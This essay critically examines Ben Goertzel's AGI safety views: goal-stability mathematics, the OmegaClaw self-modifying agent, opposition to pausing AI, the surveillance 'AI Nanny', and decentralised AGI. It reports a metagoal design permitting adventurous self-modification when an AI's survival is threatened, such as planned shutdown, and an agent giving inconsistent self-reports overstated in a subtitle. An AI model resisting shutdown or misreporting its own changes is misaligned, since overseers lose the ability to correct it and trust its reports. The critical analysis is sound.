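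*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) revived the idea of guarantees in a broader form. It proposed combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Goertzel replied within weeks with a post called "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". Two years later he told Shapira that language models had become good at working with proof-checking software, but that he thought the bottleneck was the lack of a usable formal model of the human world for the proofs to be about. This is a better objection than any of those from 2010, because it would still hold however good machines became at proving theorems.

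### The mathematics of staying compassionate

In his 2015 review of Bostrom, Goertzel tended to agree that an AGI free to rewrite itself would probably abandon its original goals. In 2026 he told Shapira that he had a "reasonably rigorous" mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate. He said the argument used fixed-point theorems, which show when repeated changes to something will settle down.

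The closest published match is the 2024 paper on metagoals, though Goertzel told Shapira that he had done much of this work in 2025. A metagoal is a goal about how to manage one's other goals. In the simplest case, it tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last:

d(next goals, current goals) < c × d(current goals, previous goals)

Here d measures how different two sets of goals are, and c is a number below 1. Suppose the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9. The next change must be smaller than 0.9, the one after that smaller than 0.81, and the changes can't add up to more than 10. So the goals settle down, but they may end up as far from where they began as ten times the size of the first change. In real life, chance events would also keep nudging them, and Goertzel expects small fluctuations to continue.

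This mathematics would stabilise a desire to make paperclips just as well as it would compassion, because nothing in it is specific to compassion. The proofs are, in the paper's words, only "roughly sketched".

The simplest metagoal also relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, a process that always brings any two starting points closer together will end in the same place wherever it starts. If that were true of all AGIs, kind and nasty ones would end up with the same values, and Goertzel says he hasn't been able to show that a nasty AGI would become kind. So for his purposes the theorem can hold only within some group of minds that are already compassionate. He seems to see it this way too, since he told Shapira that compassionate AGIs may form an "attractor basin", like a valley in which every ball rolls to the same low point, and that people should build the first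 AGI inside it. But nobody has worked out where this basin ends, so a builder could start outside it without knowing.

In the 2024 paper, Goertzel suggests mixing metagoals, so that a system keeps its goals stable in some conditions and lets them change at a moderate pace in others. If neither approach seems to let it survive or grow, it could drop both and try "more adventurous self-modification". An AGI that learns its makers plan to switch it off would meet that condition, just when they would most want its goals to stay stable.

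He has applied related mathematics to simpler systems. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes chatbots whose motives must satisfy a similar condition, so that a small disturbance doesn't grow into a large change in behaviour within a few cycles. The chatbots are test beds for ideas he hopes will scale up, and are far from human-level AGI.

Goertzel acknowledges the biggest gap in his argument, which is that it works only for a mind that can simulate the relevant part of the world and see what a change to its code would do. A system near human level can't do this well, and he hasn't found a way to prove that its goals will be stable. Shapira worried that the early, unstable versions might settle on something horrible. Goertzel considers the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, and his guarantee would begin only after it.

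So his two statements are closer than they look. In 2015 he was describing what an AGI would probably do if left to itself, and in 2026 what a carefully built one could do once it was already superintelligent and kind.

### What language models lack, and what Hyperon adds

Goertzel doubts that the systems most companies are building can follow his recipe. In January 2023 he called ChatGPT "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress towards human-level AGI. In October 2024 he said o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was a big step but not exactly towards AGI. The next day he posted a coding example under the title "GPT o1 Does Not Know What It's Doing".

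By 2026 he had four main complaints about language models on their own. They are bad at grounding their reasoning in reality, which is partly why they make things up. Their memory for events and long-term facts is poor. They don't learn continually, because companies freeze them after training, and further training tends to overwrite what they learned before. And they aren't very creative, because in his view they mostly recombine what people fed into them.

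Hyperon is meant to fill these gaps. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a mostly new rewrite of OpenCog. Hyperon stores knowledge in a network of symbols that it can inspect and revise. It adds logical reasoning and a form of learning that evolves new programs. A language model can be one component, which Goertzel compares to an oracle that the rest of the system consults. In a separate project, his team is working on a training method that might let a neural network keep learning while in use.

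His complaint about creativity is hard to reconcile with what he also told Shapira, that language models can already do mathematics and work out new physics theories. Doing so seems to take more than recombining old text.

Goertzel could reply that the models don't do this alone. He said that the loop between a language model and a program that checks its proofs is what matters in mathematics, and that the checker provides the grounding the model lacks. That is a fair point about grounding, but the checker can only reject bad proofs, and in these systems it is largely the language model that comes up with the good ones.

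He doesn't think tools go far enough, because the model itself stays frozen and can't learn from what it does. His own team's latest agent has the same limit for now, because it runs on standard language models. He says companies aren't trying to add creativity because they can make plenty of money without it.

### OmegaClaw in practice

Goertzel's team has begun to try out some of these ideas in OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with Hyperon's symbolic memory and some logical reasoning. OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code while talking to a user. Sometimes it has broken itself by doing so, and sometimes it has misread what its user wanted and done "the wrong dumb thing". The team used to let it change the running system directly, but now it tests changes on a copy of itself first.

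This resembles GOLEM's test but takes fewer resources, and it should catch changes that break the agent. Changes that subtly alter its values are harder to catch, because the copy may still seem to work well. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found a related weakness in ordinary language models. The words they used for their core values stayed stable as they modified themselves, but this didn't show that their behaviour stayed good. Models also accepted changes after a single test conversation, without accounting for luck.

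In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel told a more encouraging story about an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. Nothing else he has described comes as close to the upbringing in his recipe. A colleague had told Max that honesty is the best policy, and Goertzel wanted to explain the exceptions. He used several language models to write a 30-page mathematical paper on them in an hour or two, and gave it to Max. Max objected that the paper assumed an agent can detect its own dishonesty. In an earlier exercise, Max had reviewed seven beliefs about itself, and an outsider then found inflated beliefs that Max had missed.

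Goertzel agreed and added a new result to the paper:

H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)

H is the total amount of dishonesty, λ is the penalty for it, and θ is the share of hidden contradictions that regular audits expose. ζ stands for errors in the audits, B for the cost of putting things right, K for the cost of auditing and ε for a small error term. If the audits expose nothing, θ is zero and the formula sets no limit on dishonesty, whatever the penalty. However large the penalty, the limit can't fall below 2ζ/θ, so past a certain point only better audits can lower it.

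The objection was a good one, but the evidence for it is shaky. Max first said that the outsider's challenge had exposed five of the seven beliefs as inflated. Later it said that the outsider had caught two of the seven, and it used that figure to estimate θ. Goertzel quotes both versions without noting the difference. He also writes in his subtitle that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", although Max told him days later that the new audits weren't yet running in its main loop.

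Max's blind spot also matters for Goertzel's larger plan, because he hopes that a superintelligence will keep its goals by checking its own changes. Max checked itself and missed what an outsider could see. A far more capable mind might have fewer blind spots, but in his mathematics Goertzel either assumes that the system knows itself well or expects it to develop that knowledge because it needs it.

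### Can training teach values?

Goertzel thinks the usual way of training language models, which rewards approved outputs, produces fragile values. He calls a model that has only learned what to say "a mask, not an ally", and thinks it may fail when a situation differs from its training.

This is in tension with his 2025 post, which took the training of language models as a hint that machines can learn values. If that training really instils values, an ordinary language model can learn them without his special architecture, but if it only teaches a model what to say, its success is no evidence that machines can learn values.

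When Goertzel spoke to Shapira in May 2026, he had no results from his own design that could settle the matter. His team was still building the compassionate goal system into OmegaClaw, and he expected to start experimenting with it in the autumn.

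## Why he wants AGI built soon, in the open and without a single owner

In 2010 people commenting on Goertzel's blog told him that building AGI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. He replied in his "Scary Idea" post (hosted by IEET) that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns is "killing my grandma". He argued that advanced AGI would surely help cure disease and lengthen life. He was half joking, but has used the argument ever since.

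### The cost of waiting

Goertzel (2023) later wrote in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* that about 130,000 people die every day from diseases related to ageing, and that he had little doubt even a slightly superhuman AGI could save many of them. He also quoted the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who said there may be a 10 per cent chance that people will die if we build AGI, but a 100 per cent chance if we don't.

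Bach's line equates the death of everyone now alive with human extinction. Without AGI, everyone now alive will die eventually, but their children and grandchildren will carry on, which they couldn't do if AGI killed everyone. Even leaving future generations out, Goertzel's own figure doesn't settle whether AGI should be delayed. It comes to about 47 million deaths a year, or 0.6 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Even if AGI would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. Goertzel may think a year's delay would cut it by much less than that, but he can't show this because he won't estimate the risk.

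In the 2015 review, Goertzel praised Bostrom for separating a person's interest in when superintelligence arrives from the species' interest. Goertzel would probably live to enjoy a superintelligence built in 2030 but probably not one built in 2300, while the delay might matter little to humanity. He wasn't fully convinced that it would matter so little, because humanity might not survive the intervening centuries without AGI's help.

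He worries that as technology advances, fewer people with less training can do more damage. He wrote that he wouldn't be tremendously shocked if some obscure laboratory made a radical advance in engineering organisms the next year, perhaps including very robust pathogens. Intelligence agencies already collected far more video and audio than they could search. He thought AGI had a pretty good chance of protecting people from terrorists with such weapons, and that Bostrom had given this too little attention.

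Some of these benefits might not require AGI. In Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025), the futurist David Wood argued that AI without autonomy or a will of its own could deliver cures quickly too. If so, Goertzel's grandmother could have her medicine without anyone building AGI, which is more dangerous. Nobody knows whether such tools could do everything Goertzel hopes AGI will do.

### The pause letter

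The best-known attempt to slow AI development was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly.

Goertzel didn't sign the letter, and his essay the following month explained why at length. He called its case for an emergency "weak tea". He relied on the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", under which restricting a technology requires a strong justification and the benefits lost count against the restriction. Goertzel would accept a ban on a language model that demonstrably turned its users into murderous psychopaths, but he wouldn't ban general-purpose 3D printers just because some can print guns.

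This rule works when a society can see the harm and then change the law, as it can with 3D printers. It works badly for a machine that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to change the law if it did.

He also had practical objections to a six-month pause. He thought China could easily overtake the United States during it, and that it wouldn't persuade the people who run AI companies to support a basic income for displaced workers in poor countries. He wanted open projects to move faster than the big companies instead. He wrote in one place that a pause would slow progress towards AGI, but in another that it might speed up that progress if the companies moved their engineers from language models to better designs.

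In 2023 he opposed a pause mainly because he thought language models weren't dangerous enough to justify one. He compared their threat to that of Reddit or TikTok, because he said they couldn't act on their own or invent anything fundamentally new. By 2026 he was telling Shapira that the next version of a coding assistant might get control of nuclear and biological weapons, and he mentioned the cybersecurity risks of models such as Mythos. He can still oppose a pause, but no longer on the ground that language models aren't dangerous enough.

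The labs didn't pause. Six months after the letter, The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, hadn't expected the labs to stop, and said that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". This supports Goertzel's prediction that asking would achieve nothing, but it is little evidence of whether governments could make every company stop at once.

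### Regulation

Goertzel doubts that governments could stop AGI development. In 2015 he pointed out that they struggle to control nuclear weapons, which require special materials and expensive machinery and have few uses besides war. He argued that AGI would be harder to control because it has obvious commercial value. By October 2025, he considered a halt "next to impossible". He feared that campaigns to frighten the public would either drive the work underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous people, or lead to rules that gave a small elite control.

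Goertzel supports some forms of governance. *Participatory Framework for Creating a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, offers a guide to writing a worldwide constitution for benevolent AGI. But someone would have to enforce that constitution, and anyone who could enforce it everywhere could presumably also enforce a pause.

Some of his allies are more hopeful about governments. At the October 2025 summit on beneficial AGI in Istanbul, which Goertzel helped to organise, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project described his work to get the United Nations to govern the transition to AGI. A council of former presidents of the General Assembly had accepted a report urging the UN to do so. In his account for Mindplex, Wood called people who assume that such cooperation must fail "miserabilists". Goertzel accuses Yudkowsky of making a self-fulfilling prophecy about doom,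 but Goertzel's certainty that nobody can stop AGI could also be self-fulfilling, because people who believe it won't try.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel once proposed a much stronger form of control than any pause. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wondered whether an AI guardian might be humanity's best path. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, then developed the idea for a philosophy journal. It would work roughly like this:

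1. People build an AGI that is only mildly more intelligent than they are.
2. They connect it to a worldwide surveillance network, so that it can spot dangerous work in AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.
3. It stops that work and holds back the Singularity while people study how to bring one about safely.
4. It lets the Singularity go ahead after a fixed time or once certain conditions hold. In another version, it never does.

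The options in the last step come from *Nanny AI*, an entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg in the LessWrong forum's wiki. Another copy of the entry includes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a safe Nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. The Nanny would have to understand what people want and keep its goals while holding enormous power. Goertzel's later work strengthens this objection, since he can't show that an AGI near the human level, like the Nanny, would keep its goals.

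Goertzel wants AGI to have no single controller, so it is odd that he also proposed a single machine that watches everyone. He defended the idea again in 2015, in the same review where he argued for open-source AGI. He admitted that it would be "a kind of 'police state'", but thought that compassion and material abundance would make it unlike any police state in history. He also suggested that something similar might emerge semi-spontaneously from "sousveillance", in which ordinary people do the watching. That would fit his politics better, but it's hard to see how a system that nobody designed would give up control at the right time.

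The Nanny fits his views about timing. He wants to reach human-level AGI quickly and then proceed carefully from there. But he now expects superintelligence within about a year of AGI, which leaves very little time to build such a global guardian. When Shapira asked him in 2026 what would keep a world of powerful AIs in balance, Goertzel didn't propose a Nanny.

### How decentralisation is supposed to help

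When the web appeared in the 1990s, Goertzel decided that AI should be decentralised like the internet, with parts running on machines all over the world and no central owner. He told TechRadar, in *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, that an owner with "some narrow collection of interests" would steer the AGI's mind towards those interests. His 2024 book *The Consciousness Explosion* treats AGIs as open-ended intelligences, whose development depends heavily on their surroundings. If that's right, an AGI that develops while serving an army will turn out differently from one that develops while working in schools and hospitals.

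He also thinks that open development is "technically safer", for reasons similar to those that often make open-source software safer. Many people can read the code, find mistakes and fix them. The comparison is weaker for AGI because nobody can find a bad motive in a neural network just by reading its code, though Hyperon's symbolic memory might make this easier. Also, fixing the public version doesn't fix the copy of someone who wants to keep the old one.

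In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt, a colleague on OpenCog, doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI but looked for ways to improve the odds. They recommended that AGIs form a mutually supportive community and that people with divergent views work towards consensus. They also wanted a system's early self-improvement to go slowly, with a great deal of human involvement, but wanted advanced AGI "sooner not later".

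The last two are more compatible than they seem. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to develop AGI and its ethics together, before the world had so much computing infrastructure that someone indifferent to ethics could build AGI by brute force. This was probably their best argument for speed in 2012. By 2026 trillion-dollar companies had built that infrastructure, so it is too late to develop AGI first.

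Goertzel still wants AGI built quickly. In the subtitle of his 2023 "Beneficial AGI Manifesto", he urged readers to help bring about beneficial AGI "sooner rather than later". The first Beneficial AGI Summit, held in Panama City in early 2024, and the later one in Istanbul both included an "unconference", where participants set the programme themselves. People who had attended both remembered Panama's as excellent, but in Istanbul the scheduling app got the time zones wrong and the organisers resorted to a sheet of paper stuck to a wall. Wood concluded that "decentralisation is hard!" These problems are only slight evidence about AGI, but coordinating thousands of people who share a powerful machine will be much harder than running a conference.

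Goertzel said in the 2023 essay that decentralisation can foster "chaos, destruction and foolishness", and that the blockchain world had plenty of all three. He wants well-designed systems with democratic control rather than decentralisation for its own sake, and suggested drawing on liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. His case therefore depends on a form of government that nobody has yet tried on anything like AGI.

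### The dangerous months

The months between human-level AGI and superintelligence worry Goertzel most because people will still be able to use the machines for their own goals. He expects automation to destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and countries too poor to pay a basic income would suffer most. He also foresees terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and rival governments might race to upgrade their AGIs. He considers a wise and democratic world government science fiction, and told Shapira that the realistic choice is between Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each having an AGI and many groups around the world each having their own.

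Many groups may well be preferable to three rulers, but spreading AGI more widely adds competitors to the race Goertzel fears. A small group that upgrades its machine cautiously can fall behind just as a government can, and a thousand groups will find it harder than three governments to agree to go slowly.

After superintelligence, Goertzel expects a "mindplex", something halfway between a mind and a society. Yudkowsky coined the word for him. AIs could exchange pieces of their minds directly instead of through speech and email, so he expects them to understand one another far better than people do. He also argues that agents who share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who hide things and compete.

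Shapira found it hard to imagine how this would produce a balance. Even when cooperation benefits a group, each member can gain more by cheating, so greater efficiency for the whole doesn't guarantee peace. Even if the machines were at peace with each other, they might not treat us well. People can't swap pieces of their minds, so the members of a mindplex could cooperate with each other and leave us out. Goertzel accepted much of this. He said a mindplex could be malevolent, but he expects a good one because its members would already care about people. If so, safety depends mostly on how people build the first AGIs, not on how many there are.

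Cheating could also do harm before superintelligence, while each AGI still serves its own user. If a thousand AGIs run fishing boats on one lake, each can bring its owner more fish by taking a little extra, and together they can empty the lake. Simply giving everyone an AGI wouldn't prevent this. Compassion for everyone might, and Goertzel wants that among an AGI's main goals.

### Open code and nasty people

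In 2010 Goertzel said he was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff. In 2015 he acknowledged that such people could copy an open-source AGI and use it to make killer robots or an evil superintelligence. He weighed that risk against the benefit of the whole world's technical and moral insight. He guessed that several AGIs balancing one another would prevent disasters better than a single project, but called the question open to debate.

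In 2023 Goertzel responded to the concern that terrorists could use language models to make weapons. Researchers had used AI to suggest 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours, but he argued that terrorists lack materials rather than ideas, and that any company they hired to make a variant of a known agent would recognise it and refuse. He conceded that an AGI could invent horrifying weapons of a new kind, so his argument doesn't apply to the AGI he wants to release.

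Part of Goertzel's case for hurrying is that we can't assume defences will keep up with weapons. This is another problem for the idea of balance, because giving AGI to everyone helps attackers most if they have the advantage. If defenders have the advantage instead, there is less need to rush towards AGI.

Goertzel favours building defences. He told Shapira that he was "more d/acc than e/acc". E/acc calls for speeding up technology in general, while d/acc, an idea of the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, calls for speeding up defensive and decentralised technology. Goertzel liked Omohundro's proposal to replace the world's software with programs that a computer can prove correct, though he doubted it would guarantee protection against a rogue AGI. He complained that hardly anyone was doing this and that the money was going to copies of ChatGPT and to killer robots. His complaint is a good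 argument for changing what people build, but it doesn't justify building everything faster.

### The charge of elitism

Goertzel thinks many of his opponents want a chosen few to build AGI, a position he called "Friendly AI vanguardism" in 2015. Bostrom had suggested that the scientists on an international AGI project might have to live cut off from the rest of the world, and that a project sponsored by all of humanity could employ just one scientist. Goertzel wondered whether that scientist would be Yudkowsky. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the plan "the highway to tyranny" because people with guns and money would control the few who controlled AGI. Goertzel was criticizing Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their institutes rather than effective altruism, the wider charitable movement in which many people share their concern about AI.

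He was right to ask who would control such a project, but Bostrom had partly answered him. Bostrom distinguished the people who do the work from the people who decide what it is for, and thought a very small team could serve aims that many people had helped to set. The charge fits the 2023 letter even less well, since the letter says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yudkowsky calls for governments to shut down nearly all advanced AI research, so he is asking for nobody to build AGI, not for an elite to build it. The better objection is that enforcing a ban would give governments a lot of power, and some officials might exempt their own laboratories.

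### If everyone went twice as fast

Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would make every AI breakthrough arrive in half the time. Goertzel first wished for a better dial, since it matters who is building the AI. Then he said he would speed everyone up, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". Suppose he is right, and that in January 2027 his team is two years from AGI and its nearest rival is three:

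| | Normal speed | Everyone twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's team reaches AGI | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| The rival reaches AGI | January 2030 | July 2028 |
| His lead | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time left for safety work | 24 months | 12 months |

The order stays the same, but Goertzel's lead and the time for safety work both halve. If safety researchers also worked twice as fast, they could do as much as before, but parliaments, courts and treaty negotiators would still have a year less. Goertzel also wants his AGI to spend perhaps six to twelve months upgrading itself carefully, and it would have much less room for caution with only six months before a rival arrives.

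Goertzel reckons that getting to AGI a year earlier could also save some 47 million people from diseases of ageing. But if a rival is ahead, speeding up development just brings forward the AGI he fears. He gave Shapira little reason to think Goertzel's team will win. He said that it needs far more computing power and that he doesn't aim to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes to make up the difference with volunteers, as Linux did, and with spare capacity in people's phones and laptops.

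### What he stands to gain

Goertzel has a professional and financial interest in the future he recommends. SingularityNET launched a cryptocurrency token in 2017 and kept a reserve of tokens to pay developers. In 2024 it formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol to merge their tokens into one called ASI. Shapira put its market value at $541 million in the 2026 debate. Goertzel described a future customer who pays $500 a month for an AI system from OpenBGI, his newest organisation. The system would run largely on the Alliance's blockchain, which would convert the payment into ASI tokens and so create demand for them. He therefore isn't a neutral judge of whether AGI should be decentralised, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he held many of them long before the token existed.

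The Alliance has had difficulties since. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, saying it needed independent control of its token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol Accused of Dumping $120 Million in Fetch.ai Tokens* covers a later allegation that Ocean moved that sum to an exchange or private dealer. Ocean also complained that the Alliance was slow and cared more about show than products, which SingularityNET and Fetch.ai dispute. At one point in 2026, CoinDesk's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* listed the token at about $218 million, still under Fetch.ai's old symbol, FET. In July, Hayes reported in *Beyond the Token Merger* that the blockchain was still a test network for developers. Goertzel had told Shapira to expect the full launch around the end of the year.

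Under Goertzel's plan, thousands or millions of people would govern AGI together. But three organisations that agreed on the general aim couldn't stay together for two years, even though they had only tokens and software to share.

OpenBGI is his attempt to protect that plan from commercial pressure. It will have a company and a non-profit, each with its own money and staff, which he says is how OpenAI should have been set up. OpenAI also began with promises of openness, but Goertzel believes it turned into a fairly conventional business. He wants legal agreements that will stop OpenBGI's company from squashing the non-profit once they have AGI, and his team was still working on these agreements in May 2026.
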